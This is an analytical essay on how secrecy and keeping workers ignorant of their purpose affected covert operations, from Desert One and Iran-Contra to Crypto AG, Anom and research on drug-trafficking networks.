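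The planners could have allowed for such bad luck by sending more helicopters. Holloway's group thought that unconstrained planners would have wanted at least ten, and that only secrecy prevented the actual planners from launching eleven. If, for illustration, each helicopter independently had a 20% chance of dropping out, at least six would get through about 80% of the time with eight helicopters and about 99% of the time with eleven. The three extra helicopters would then be worth taking unless they raised the chance of discovery by more than about 19 percentage points.

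The real benefit would have been smaller, because the dust threatened all the helicopters at once. The planners also had a better reason for choosing eight than fear of discovery, because their analysis of 18 months of failure records seemed to show that eight were enough.

### The case for strict secrecy

The rescuers had to surprise the captors, who might otherwise have moved or killed the hostages. The secrecy held until after the aircraft had left Iran. Holloway's group was reluctant to criticise rules that had kept the secret, and called the question of too much or too little secrecy its most controversial issue. Each additional reviewer, flight or radio message would have carried some risk of exposure. The group admitted that nobody could predict how far the commanders could have relaxed the rules before the secret got out.

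They still thought most of their alternatives would have been safe with more precisely planned secrecy. They recommended "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure". The commanders would still have restricted information strictly, but they would have asked who could use a particular fact instead of telling everyone as little as possible.

The investigators also agreed unanimously that no change or combination of changes could have guaranteed success. The helicopters that reached Desert One were 50 to 85 minutes late, so even with six in working order, there might not have been enough darkness left for the next stage. After that, the soldiers would still have had to storm the embassy.

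Some of the worst decisions had little to do with secrecy. A C-130 could have guided the helicopters through the dust, but the planners didn't use one because they expected good weather and thought the difference in speed would complicate the flight. Odom called this omission "wholly inexcusable". He agreed that secrecy had made most of the other major problems worse, but he also blamed rivalry between the services, muddled responsibility for air operations and foot-dragging by the intelligence agencies. By contrast, the planners decided against sending a plane ahead to check the weather mainly for secrecy, because they feared another flight along the route would attract attention.

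### Missiles described as drilling equipment

In 1985, officials on the National Security Council staff secretly helped Israel sell American-made missiles to Iran. They hoped that Iran would in return arrange the release of Americans whom militants were holding in Lebanon. The United States officially opposed arms sales to Iran. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional investigation, reconstructs one shipment in detail from cables, notes and testimony.

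The plan for November was to fly 80 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles from Israel to a European country, which the investigators called Country 15, and from there to Iran. The planners agreed on a cover story that the cargo was oil-drilling equipment. They could not tell that story to the government of Country 15 because missiles needed special handling at the airport, so that government knew the cargo was missiles.

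Officials in the transit country asked the American embassy about the flights. Nobody had told the embassy about the operation, so the diplomats replied that the United States had not authorised the shipment and that it went against American policy. The government refused to let the missiles through, and one of its officials cited the embassy's answer as the reason. The diplomats had done their job properly with the information they had. Oliver North, the official running the operation, then asked the embassy to help reverse the decision, but it was too late.

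Haste made matters worse. An Israeli cargo jet took off with all 80 missiles before Country 15 had given permission, and had to turn back. The planners then lost the jet because the Israelis had reserved it for only a limited time. To save money, an Israeli arms dealer then released the smaller planes meant for the second leg. Country 15 was still willing to consider the flights if the Americans would state the cargo, route and purpose in a diplomatic note. They refused, apparently because they did not want a written record.

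The CIA offered a proprietary, an airline it secretly owned, and a CIA official asked whether the airline could move 80 pieces of "sensitive hi priority cargo". The crew either already knew the cargo was missiles or guessed it from the look of the crates, and they told their manager. He knew that a broker had recently been looking for planes to take ammunition to Iran labeled as medicine, and he concluded that this was the same cargo. They flew it even though they had seen through the secret.

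The plane left Israel on 24 November with 18 missiles and no cargo list. At a stop on the way, customs officials wanted to inspect the load, but the pilot seems to have talked them out of it. Air traffic controllers in the next country demanded a clearance number and rejected the one he made up. He argued with them for an hour and a half while reporting false positions that did not match their radar.

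That country's government had agreed to help, but it now had three descriptions of the same cargo. The CIA had said it was spare parts for the oil industry, the airline had called it medical supplies in a telex, and the pilot told the controllers he was carrying military equipment. A cover story has to match wherever people use it, and the people telling this one had not agreed on what to say. Last-minute changes to the route and destination, which came more from haste than from secrecy, added to the suspicion.

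The plane reached Tehran on 25 November with 18 HAWK missiles, but no hostages were released. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Iran-Contra Affairs*, these were the only complete HAWK missiles Iran received during the affair, although six other shipments of military equipment arrived. Iran rejected the missiles because it wanted ones that could hit high-flying aircraft. The HAWK could not do this, and apparently nobody arranging the sale knew that.

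The HAWK missiles were unsuited to what Iran wanted them for, and somebody who knew both the missile's capabilities and Iran's purpose could have caught the mistake before the plane left. Henry Gaffney, a Pentagon official, wrote a paper on supplying HAWKs to Iran, but his superiors had asked him about legal requirements and concealment, and he also covered price, stocks and political drawbacks. It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed, because the middlemen stood to profit from a large sale and had little reason to ask awkward questions.

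The officials also kept out people who might have stopped the sale. Secretary of State George Shultz, who opposed it, complained that he learned of the shipment too late to do anything. The CIA had warned other agencies in 1984 that the Iranian middleman, Manucher Ghorbanifar, was a fabricator. Yet one participant testified that the president's national security adviser had kept the agency out of an earlier sale for fear of leaks. The congressional findings in Brown University's *The Majority Report* describe a small group of officials who believed it threatened their objectives if other people knew what they were doing.

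Outside reviewers of the rescue mission would have wanted it to succeed, so the planners could have shown them the plan at little risk. In the missile deal, however, the people best placed to find mistakes were often the ones most likely to object to the deal itself, so officials could not easily have sought their help without also giving them a chance to end it.

### Ten million dollars in the wrong account

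North was also helping to fund the Contras, the armed opponents of Nicaragua's Sandinista government. The United States had begun supporting them by December 1981, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987). Congress later cut off military aid, and American officials looked for money abroad. In 1986 the sultan of Brunei agreed to give $10 million. The money was meant for the Swiss bank account of Lake Resources, a company North used for secret operations, but two digits in the account number were swapped. It went into a stranger's account, and the Contras never received it.

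Secrecy left few people who could catch the wrong account number. A charity expecting $10 million would have had an accounts department that knew the right number and was waiting for the payment. Here only a handful of people knew which account the money was supposed to reach, and the donor could not look up the number in any public record. Secrecy probably did not cause the mistake itself, since people mistype numbers in open organisations too.

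### Operations without an inquiry

Both inquiries took place because something had gone wrong. If the pilot of No. 5 had flown on for another 25 minutes and the rescue had succeeded, people might have praised the same strict secrecy. Investigators examined the missile shipment only after the wider affair became public in November 1986. If the arms sales had stayed secret, few people would have heard about the plane with three different cargoes.

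Failures alone cannot show how often secrecy ruins an operation, and nobody has the matching figures for successful operations. Suppose that 20 of 100 secret operations fail, and that 15 of those 20 had no independent review. If 60 of the 80 successful operations also had none, the failure rate is 20% with or without a review, so the 15 failures are not evidence that reviews help.

An operation can also fail because of too little secrecy. When a plan leaks early, its leaders may cancel it before it starts, and the public may never hear about it. Inquiries are therefore more likely to examine operations that stayed secret long enough for something else to go wrong, which makes too much secrecy look like a more common problem than too little.

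Investigators also know how the operation ended. Holloway's group deliberately looked for decisions that might have gone differently, and warned that much of its criticism came from hindsight. An investigator who knows that three of the eight helicopters dropped out will look for reasons why eight were too few.

The Son Tay raid offers a limited comparison. In November 1970 American forces secretly flew to Son Tay, near Hanoi, to free prisoners of war. They reached the camp, but the prisoners were no longer there. General Leroy Manor, who commanded the raid, later sat on Holloway's group. Odom noted that C-130s guided the raid's helicopters, and Benson adds that specialist weather observers had gathered data for it. So at least one secret mission had included two of the precautions missing in Iran.

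## Intelligence fronts and people who did not know whom they served

The calutron operators at Oak Ridge and the helicopter crews who flew to Desert One knew which government they were working for, but most of the staff of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, did not. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company, and both wanted to read its customers' messages. Most of the staff believed they were helping governments around the world keep those messages secret.

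Miller (2020) revealed the arrangement in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century*. He relied mainly on an internal CIA history from 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Both come from the services that ran the operation and describe it as a triumph. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, accepts the CIA history as authentic in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), but notes that some details about Switzerland are wrong.

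### Questions that stop at a go-between

A cutout, like the broker in the machine-shop example, hides the principal but also has to relay the workers' questions and corrections. How much the relaying matters depends on what the workers need to ask. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid Crypto AG's new owners behind shares that carried no names. According to the BND's history, the firm's yearly fee was mainly a reward for keeping quiet and going along with the arrangement, and only partly payment for its work. The firm's silence didn't harm the product because nobody needed to ask the lawyers about cipher machines.

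The machines' algorithms, the rules for scrambling a message, were harder to explain. Many came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, but executives often led staff to believe they came from the German company Siemens. This cover story held up better than the three that clashed during the HAWK shipment, partly because some of it was true. Siemens did advise Crypto AG, and according to *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020), the two companies had made a formal agreement in 1955 that included sharing expertise.

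Engineers at Crypto AG who found a weak spot in a design often could not ask the designer about it, because the designer was an American codebreaker they didn't know existed. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, knew who had supplied the designs but could not say.

News also travelled slowly in the other direction. *Operation RUBICON*, by the Crypto Museum, whose staff advised the journalists, describes a visit to Belgrade in late November 1978, when Yugoslav officials showed two Crypto AG employees that they could break one of the company's machines. The next month, two NSA staff flew to Frankfurt with a suitable repair and learned that Crypto AG's engineers had already given the Yugoslavs their own. If the NSA had been able to talk to the engineers directly, it could have asked them to wait.

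### Repairing a flaw that was there on purpose

An electronic cipher machine can encrypt a message by combining it with a long stream of random-looking characters, which the recipient's machine reproduces and removes. If the stream soon repeats, codebreakers can line up passages that used the same stretch and work out what they say. In the 1960s Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever designer could make the stream repeat quickly while the machine's output still looked random. Crypto AG later made secure versions of its products for friendly governments and weakened versions for everyone else.

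The weaknesses in the machines had to escape the notice of both the customers' experts and the company's own engineers. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, made several trips to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints. He replaced the weak algorithm in the Syrian army's voice encryptor with a secure one, apparently without permission from headquarters. The NSA was well placed to detect the change because it was trying to read the messages, and it soon noticed that it no longer could. Wagner fired Frutiger in March 1977.

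The CIA was furious with Wagner for dismissing Frutiger. Its officers believed that Frutiger had worked out the secret, and they would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet, even though an ordinary company might well dismiss an engineer who changed a customer's equipment without permission.

In the autumn of 1978 the Egyptians complained about their teleprinter encryption. The NSA designed a repair that made the device harder to break but left its messages readable. Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know who owned the company, had designed changes that would have made it unbreakable. After an argument inside the company, the Egyptians received the NSA's version.

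Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer, in 1978. NSA officials had warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm so strong that they feared they would be unable to read it, and the company built 50 machines with it before executives noticed. It sold those 50 to banks, to keep them away from foreign governments, and put the rigged algorithm into the rest. Caflisch later told Miller, "Not all questions appeared to be welcome".

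All three engineers were doing their jobs well. At Crypto AG, ignorance of the purpose led them to treat an intended feature as a mistake, whereas in most of the earlier cases it kept workers from noticing real mistakes. Workers catch errors by comparing a product with what they think it is for, so good workers who are given a false purpose will push the product towards it. If the true purpose requires something that looks like a defect, better workers do more damage because they are more likely to find and correct it.

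Such a defect is hard to hide from skilled staff. If, for example, a company has five able engineers and each has a 20% chance of finding a planted weakness in any given year, the chance that none of them finds it in three years is 0.8 to the fifteenth power, or less than 4%. Crypto AG's owners could have reduced the risk of discovery by hiring worse engineers, but the company had to compete for customers who wanted modern, reliable machines.

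### A weakness that the owners needed to know about

Spörndli's curiosity also helped the people he was unknowingly working against. In February 1979 he discovered that he could break the company's main line of machines with just 100 characters of a message in both original and encrypted form. Such an attack is realistic because official messages often begin with standard phrases that an attacker can guess. Crypto AG had already sold more than 1,700 of the machines, and the NSA had expected the algorithm to last at least 20 years.

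The NSA designed a replacement that resisted this attack. The NSA and the Germans could still read the messages, but with considerably more difficulty. In June the Argentine navy found the same weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires, where he could offer the new version immediately. If Spörndli had been less thorough, Wagner might not have had a replacement ready.

Unwitting engineers can help test a disguise because they know roughly what the customer's experts know and, like those experts, are looking for real flaws. The principal benefits as long as it hears about a discovery first and controls the repair. In Syria, Frutiger made the repair himself, and the owners found out only when they could no longer read the messages. In the Argentine case, the warning reached the NSA in time for it to disguise the flaw better.

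This way of working didn't last, partly because Caflisch soon broke the replacement too and the owners could not keep rejecting good designs without giving a reason. Wagner once told a few members of the research department that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". This seems to have calmed them, because they took it to mean that the German government was imposing restrictions. Like the ballistics expert Joseph Hirschfelder at Los Alamos, they drew the wrong conclusion from the part of the truth they were given.

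### The witting mathematician

The owners decided they needed someone in the research department who knew the secret. After Frutiger left, they appointed two men from Siemens, one after the other. According to Crypto Museum, the first was a capable engineer who could not cope with angry customers, suspicious colleagues and the need to deceive both. He developed a drinking problem and lost his job after a traffic accident. His successor was better organised but no more able to handle the secrecy.

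In 1979 they finally recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, and told him who really owned the company. Every six weeks he met secretly with NSA and German codebreakers to agree on new algorithms, then brought the designs to the engineers, who found it hard to argue with someone of his reputation. In 1981 the company released one of his algorithms, which could withstand an advanced version of the attack Spörndli had found but still let the owners read the messages.

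Widman also knew which complaints to worry about. When the Egyptians said their machines were insecure, he questioned them, found that they were criticising features unrelated to security, and concluded that they were guessing. An unwitting engineer might have responded by strengthening the machine, and a witting manager without Widman's training might have panicked.

Even with his skill and authority, Widman found that the hardest part of his job was explaining to colleagues why he had to rework their strong algorithms. The owners had wanted a workforce that didn't know the truth, but they came to depend on one person who knew it and understood the mathematics. The CIA history calls him the "irreplaceable man". He had to keep intervening because his colleagues kept trying to improve the product, whereas Mary Frankel at Los Alamos could finish writing her instructions and let others work.

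### Suspicion without consequences

The engineers' suspicions did not end the operation. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and were planting weaknesses in its machines. Its report does not name him, but the date and job match Frutiger's.

The police asked army communications specialists to examine a suspect machine. The specialists did not get one until 1982, and a year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. They had noticed that the machine's circuits did not match its manual, but they were increasingly focused on the security of Switzerland's own equipment and had no resources left for the police's question.

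A second inquiry began after Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992 and held him for nine months. In 1994 the Swiss police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest knew only rumours. Some of the 21 may have held back, but their answers are consistent with a few specialists having good evidence and most of the workforce having none. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had learned the truth in the autumn of 1993, but it told the police that it had no evidence of foreign services behind the company.

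As with Iraq's long-range gun, a worker's warning did the principal little harm because nobody managed, or wanted, to act on it.

Frutiger gave a different account in a 2020 newspaper interview, in which he claimed that he had known about the operation all along, had actively worked with the CIA and NSA, and had left because of his conscience. If that is true, his repair for Syria was closer to insider sabotage than to an honest engineer's mistake. His account would not affect the cases of Spörndli and Caflisch, which are better examples of error-catching that worked against the principal.

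Bühler's case shows both an advantage and a danger of keeping sales staff ignorant. He couldn't tell his Iranian interrogators who owned the company, because he did not know. But he also did not know the risk he took each time he flew to Tehran, and he came home traumatised and suspicious. The company dismissed him in March 1993, against the wishes of the BND and CIA. According to Crypto Museum, he telephoned Frutiger a week later. His story soon reached the press, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. The BND sold its share to the CIA that year, but Iran was buying the machines again almost immediately.

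The false purpose also misdirected some of the sales work. Nigeria bought a large shipment of machines, but two years later the owners had still obtained no intelligence from them. A company representative investigated and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging. A salesman who thought the goal was to sell machines would have considered the sale a success.

All the same, the operation succeeded on its owners' terms. By 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG. Fifty secure machines in banks were a small loss by comparison. Most of the company's work served both the business and the spying, since a better keyboard or a friendlier service visit helped sell the machines, and selling them helped the owners read more messages. The interests of the staff and the owners conflicted mainly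 over the algorithm, which only a few people could judge.

### Anom

The FBI ran a similar but shorter scheme through Anom, which sold encrypted phones to criminals. Every message also went to investigators, though the buyers believed that the police could not read them. When the FBI, the Australian Federal Police and Europol revealed the operation in June 2021, after less than three years, they reported more than 800 arrests and 27 million messages from about 12,000 phones.

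The journalist Joseph Cox interviewed people who had worked on Anom and found that developers of the app did not know about the FBI's involvement. The distributors didn't know either, though they allegedly knew they were part of a criminal business. American prosecutors charged 17 people with helping to run or distribute the phones and accused them of knowing that the buyers were criminals.

For most of the work, it made no difference who the principal was. Until the arrests, the FBI and the sellers both wanted as many criminals as possible to rely on the phones. A developer who fixed a crash helped with that, and so did a distributor with a good reputation among traffickers. Their interests conflicted only over the hidden copying of messages. In March 2021, an anonymous blogger who had examined a phone came close to exposing the copying, writing that the phone was sending data to servers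 in Australia and the United States. The post later disappeared, and the operation continued for about three more months.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

A worker with only a few seconds to do a simple job has little chance to improve or spoil it. On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport and smeared the nerve agent VX on his face. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a hidden-camera show.

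No court ever decided whether to believe the two women. In August 2018 a Malaysian judge ruled that the evidence was strong enough to require both to answer the murder charge, and he thought it pointed to a well-planned conspiracy with four North Korean suspects. The prosecution dropped the charge against Aisyah in March 2019. The next month Huong pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of causing hurt by dangerous means and was free by May.

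If the women were telling the truth, their ignorance did not make the attack less effective. The prank required the same movements as the murder, so they did not have to make any choices that the cover story could distort. Telling them the truth would have given them a reason to refuse, and probably wouldn't have helped them carry out the attack any better.

Their ignorance may have made the crime easier to solve. Police arrested Huong when she went back to the same airport two days later, and they arrested Aisyah the following day. Someone who thinks she has played a joke has no reason to hide, and she can describe the people who hired her. The four North Koreans had left Malaysia on the day of the killing, but investigators soon identified them. The deception kept the women from learning the purpose until the killing was done, but police were still able to identify the principal.

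### Recruits for sabotage in Europe

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European authorities have accused Russian intelligence of using people recruited online to start fires, send dangerous parcels and damage property. By December 2025, the Associated Press had counted about 145 incidents in Europe that Western officials blamed on Russia or its allies, though that total also includes other disruption, such as cyberattacks. In September 2025, Lithuanian prosecutors announced that they had identified 15 suspects in the case of parcels that caught fire in Germany, Poland and Britain in July 2024.

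Many of these recruits were unwitting in a different sense from Crypto AG's engineers. A person who sets fire to a warehouse at night knows that it is a crime, but he may not know who wants it burned or why. Someone who posts a parcel may know even less.

A fire in March 2024 at an east London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine shows why it is hard to blame poor results on secrecy. The organiser, Dylan Earl, who was sentenced to 17 years in prison in October 2025, knew that he was working for Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. He hired others to start the fire. According to messages that prosecutors presented in court, Earl's Russian contact complained afterwards that he had acted without approval, and that they could have done more damage if they had coordinated. Earl made this mistake even though he knew the purpose. He was impatient and could reach his contact only by text message.

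Other recruits did what the principal wanted despite being young and inexperienced. In November 2025 a Lithuanian court convicted a Ukrainian who had been 17 when he set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius. Prosecutors traced the plot to Russian military intelligence through a chain of intermediaries. He didn't need to understand the strategy behind the attack to carry it out. In the parcel plot, three parcels caught fire and a fourth did not. Even a courier who knew the purpose could hardly have repaired a faulty device without also knowing how it worked.

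In these cases, lack of skill and poor coordination probably harmed the results more than ignorance of the purpose did. There is no good way to measure the difference, because the count of 145 does not separate recruits who knew whom they were serving from those who didn't, and people who end up in court may be clumsier than those who escape. Failure is also hard to define, since a small fire that makes the news and occupies dozens of detectives may be good enough for a principal who wants to frighten people and exhaust the police.

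### Long jobs and short ones

The four cases differ in how long the work took, how much skill it needed and how much opportunity the workers had to ask questions.

| Case | Length of the work | Skill needed | Room for questions | Main problem for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Decades | High for the engineers | Plenty, but managers could not answer honestly | Engineers repaired deliberate flaws |
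| Anom | Under three years | High for developers, modest for sellers | Ordinary questions about an ordinary product | Somebody might find the hidden copying |
| Killing of Kim Jong-nam | Seconds | Very low | Little need for any once the women knew what to do | The women were easy to catch and could describe who hired them |
| Sabotage in Europe | Mostly hours or days | Usually low | Little, often by text message | Careless or badly coordinated recruits |

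Long jobs also tend to be skilled ones, so these cases can't show whether length or skill matters more. People on a long job have time to become suspicious, and if they are skilled, they can also check their suspicions. The engineers at Crypto AG had the time and the skill, as well as laboratories for testing the machines.

The comparison with Anom suggests that neither is enough to cause trouble by itself. Anom's developers were also skilled, and they worked on the product for months or years. But the FBI wanted nearly everything about the phone to work as well as its users believed it did, so a conscientious developer could fix very little to the FBI's disadvantage. At Crypto AG, the most important part of the product had to be worse than it looked, yet the company employed people to improve it.

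## Criminal networks in court records and wiretaps

Unlike Crypto AG's owners, drug traffickers usually can't wait years for results. Police have recorded many traffickers at work, and criminologists use the wiretaps and court files to study what they call the *efficiency–security tradeoff*, the choice between getting things done and staying out of sight. Security here means anything that lowers the risk of arrest, such as making fewer calls or smaller deals. It seldom means hiding the purpose from the workers, because most people in a drug ring know about the drugs. Better evidence on unwitting workers comes from a fraud that recruits people to forward parcels from home.

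### How soon a group has to act

The best-known version of the tradeoff comes from Morselli, Giguère and Petit, who in 2007 compared the hijackers of 11 September 2001 with a network that imported drugs into Montreal. The analyst Valdis Krebs had pieced together the hijackers' contacts from news reports. These contacts formed long chains, while the drug importers clustered around a few well-connected people.

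Morselli and colleagues attributed the difference to *time-to-task*, roughly how long a group can wait before it has to act. According to *Criminal networks* (Diviák, 2019), they reasoned that people who want money want it soon, so they need frequent contact and accept the exposure it brings. People with an ideological goal can plan for longer and keep contact to a minimum. A smuggler with a shipment every three weeks has to agree on a price, a vehicle and a meeting place each time, but someone preparing a single attack over two years can go for weeks without calling anyone.

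Two cases can't establish a general rule, especially when the data came from journalists in one and police in the other. Later tests gave mixed results. In Diviák's review, a network of militant suffragettes became sparser and less centralised as it grew more covert, as the theory predicts. But a Dutch jihadist network leaned towards efficiency, and a comparison of five Turkish drug networks with five that mixed drugs and terrorism found no systematic difference in structure.

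A group's position on the tradeoff can also change when the risk changes. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, followed a trafficking network that police were targeting intensively and found that it became less centralised.

### An arrest in the middle of an investigation

Most court files end with the arrests, so they rarely show how traffickers behave after losing a central member. *Come at the king, you best not miss* (Berlusconi, 2021) covers an exception, Operation Cicala, an Italian investigation of a group that bought cocaine and hashish in Spain and smuggled them to Italy. Some members belonged to the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. Two teams of prosecutors were watching a trafficker whom Berlusconi calls N3. Because police forces communicated poorly, one team had him arrested in June 2009 while the other was still gathering evidence.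 The second team kept listening to the rest of the group for another year.

Berlusconi worked from the prosecutor's request to hold the suspects in custody, which includes transcripts of their calls. She counted two people as linked if the file showed them cooperating by phone or in person, and divided the investigation into three periods.

| | Before the arrest (217 days) | First period after (197 days) | Second period after (197 days) |
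|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Links | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Average contacts per person | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Contacts of the best-connected person | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Drug consignments | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Berlusconi concluded that the network had moved towards security. The averages exaggerate the move, because N3 was the best-connected person. Removing only him and his 26 links from the first period would lower the average from 4.6 to 3.9, more than half of the fall. Only 27 of the original 63 people appear in the second period, and the newcomers may simply have had fewer contacts.

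Some of the change looks like caution. A trafficker called N2 began to reach certain buyers in Calabria through another member, N1, instead of directly. N1 was a kind of cutout, but he was part of the business and could arrange meetings, so he could probably relay questions better than Crypto AG's lawyers could have. By the last period, chains like this one were more common than Berlusconi's statistical model would predict by chance.

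She also suggests that senior members withdrew from daily operations for a while, but the evidence for this is weaker. Before the arrest, a senior member's odds of being linked to any given person were about 1.7 times those of a junior member. In the next period the ratio was about 1.5. This is no longer clearly different from equal odds, but the drop from 1.7 is well within the margin of error.

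The group had organised a consignment about every three weeks before the arrest, but managed only one about every fourteen weeks afterwards. Caution can't fully explain the drop, because the group had also lost N3's haulage company, whose lorries carried the drugs, and his Romanian suppliers. Police had also seized about half of the earlier consignments, and someone had to cover those losses.

*The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, 2014) combined Dutch police data with simulations. In the simulations, criminal networks could become stronger after an attack but less secure. Berlusconi thinks such simulations may underestimate how hard it is to find replacements whom the other members trust.

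### Blond women and bad fish

The traffickers knew the police might be listening. N3 told a colleague that "these phones are tapped", and members often changed their SIM cards. They also spoke in code. One man complained that the fish from last time had gone bad, meaning the drugs were of poor quality. Another said he had spent the night with a blond woman, again meaning drugs, although "the blond girl" was also a group member's nickname.

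That could have caused confusion, but none of the conversations Berlusconi quotes shows one trafficker misunderstanding another. The code hid the subject only from outsiders, so it did much less damage than a cover story told to a worker. The traffickers could still catch errors because both speakers already knew what they were discussing. The man with the bad fish was reporting a fault in the goods, and his listener could act on it.

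The code failed when someone needed to be exact. One trafficker said that the shoes were not good ones and then added that "quality is only 70%". He needed to convey the purity of a drug, but nobody measures shoes by percentage, so the number revealed what he meant, much as the dimensions had with Iraq's steel tubes.

N3's arrest in June 2009 made no difference to how the traffickers talked. They made fewer calls, but the number had already begun to fall in May.

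### Five years in a simulated cocaine business

Researchers can observe only one history of arrests in a real network. To compare different ones, Manzi and Calderoni, in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026), built a computer model of a cocaine business and simulated the same five years thousands of times, varying the arrests. They based it on the court file of Operation Beluga, an investigation of a clan in Naples. The simulated group starts with 44 members, who buy cocaine in bulk, pack it into doses and sell it on the street.

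"Efficient" groups in the model buy larger amounts, recruit for skill and can pay more. "Secure" groups buy less, wait for better conditions before buying and recruit people they trust. Every month, an efficient group has a 90% chance of losing one member to a routine arrest, compared with 10% for a secure one. Even so, without any large police operation, about 85% of the efficient groups were still active after five years, against fewer than half of the secure groups, which tended to run out of money.

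Manzi and Calderoni then put every group through the same large operation after two years. The table shows the share still active at the end.

| Members arrested | Efficient groups | Secure groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 12.4% |

Caution hardly helps here because it doesn't keep the police away. In a second set of runs, secure groups faced fewer large operations, which came later and caught fewer people. Secure groups then survived more often than efficient ones, except when each operation aimed to arrest only 10% of the members, in which case roughly 26% of efficient groups and 21% of secure groups survived. When operations aimed at 40%, only about 5% of efficient groups survived, while secure groups did at least as well as in the table.

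The size of this advantage depends on how much less attention secure groups are assumed to attract than efficient ones. Manzi and Calderoni chose that value, and they acknowledge that without extra attention to penalize them, efficient groups would automatically win. No study has measured the real difference well enough to set the value.

The comparison also depends on which groups are chosen. The model's scale runs from 0, the most secure, to 1, the most efficient, and the results use 0.4 for the secure group and 0.8 for the efficient one. At 0 and 0.2, more than 95% of groups collapsed whatever the police did. At 1, only about 20% collapsed even under intensive enforcement. So moderately cautious groups could do better than moderately efficient ones, but extremely cautious groups did not. The most efficient groups did best of all, though this may be due more to the model than to conditions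 in Naples.

Even in the second set of runs, 29% of the secure groups had failed before their first large police operation was due, compared with 8% of the efficient ones. Unlike the uninformed workers in the ten-step example, the simulated groups fail for lack of money, not because anyone misunderstands an instruction. The model has no variable for what a packer knows, although the Naples clan did share information on a need-to-know basis.

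### Relatives and old partners

The sociologist Nigel Fielding and others object that many criminal networks are barely covert and run on familiarity and trust. If they are right, many criminals feel only weak pressure from the efficiency–security tradeoff.

Operation Cicala provides considerable support for this objection. N3's wife and two sons worked in the business. Before N3's arrest, the odds that two relatives worked together were about 13 times those of an otherwise similar unrelated pair, and relatives remained much more likely to work together in both later periods. People who believed their phones were tapped still used them to talk about drugs. These traffickers took precautions, but they relied heavily on people who were unlikely to betray them.

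Trust also makes a network's shape hard to interpret. Diviák points out that someone worried about informers may deal only with a small circle in which everyone knows everyone. The circle is dense and easy for police to spot, so its members seem to care about speed, although they formed it for safety. Crossley, in *Strengths and vulnerabilities*, notes that early researchers expected secrecy to produce particular structures, while later studies found various ones. This may be why the two camps that Everton and Cunningham describe, one expecting sparse networks and the other dense ones, can both find examples.

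People who delegate covertly can choose workers they trust instead of keeping workers ignorant. A smuggler can tell his brother-in-law what is in the lorry and benefit from his judgement, because the brother-in-law will probably not go to the police. He is like the informed workers in the ten-step example who report only 2% of the time, so not telling him about the cargo would be a mistake. But families are small, and after an arrest or a quarrel a group may have no trusted person left with the right skill. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008), in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks*, argue that problems of trust, distance and coordination often make clandestine networks less adaptable than people suppose.

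### Who appears in the files

Police records cover only the people police noticed. Morselli (2009), in *Inside Criminal Networks*, asks whether intercepted networks are simply the ones that failed. A group that spoke only in person, or whose members never attracted attention, would be missing from the comparison, and it might well be the best example of security. Even within a known group, the most careful members leave the fewest traces. Some of the Cicala traffickers mentioned using Skype, which the police couldn't tap at the time.

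The files contain even less information about what people knew. In Berlusconi's data, a link means that two suspects cooperated, whether one explained the whole shipment to the other or only said where to park. N3's lorries carried legal goods along with the drugs. A driver who knew nothing would have been useful to N3, but would look the same as a partner in a network diagram. Berlusconi could not identify the task of 8 of the 63 people in the first period.

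Morselli and Giguere (2006), in *Legitimate strengths in criminal networks*, studied people from the legitimate world who had dealings with a drug-importing network. They found that most had nominal roles and contributed little to the network's structure. But a person with one contact can still do something essential, like driving the lorry, and having a legitimate job doesn't mean someone is unaware of the crime.

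### Forwarding parcels from home

Reshipping fraud leaves better records of unwitting work, because its organisers manage their recruits through websites. In *Drops for Stuff*, Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015) worked with the FBI and American postal inspectors to analyse data from seven such sites, which operated at various times between 2010 and 2015.

The operators of a reshipping site recruit workers and rent them out to fraudsters for a flat fee or a share of the goods' value. The recruits think they have found a part-time job with a shipping company. They receive parcels at home, check the contents, repack them, attach a prepaid label and post them abroad. The fraudsters have bought the goods with stolen card details and will resell them there.

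| Site | Period covered | Parcels | Workers on record | Parcels per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 months | 1,960 | 82 | Unclear |
| B | 9 months | 1,493 | 8 | Unclear |
| C | 9 months | 5,996 | 881 | 6.8 |
| F | 2 months | 991 | 53 | 18.7 |

Most parcels at sites A and B had no worker attached, possibly because the operators had deleted the accounts, so these sites probably used many more people than the table shows.

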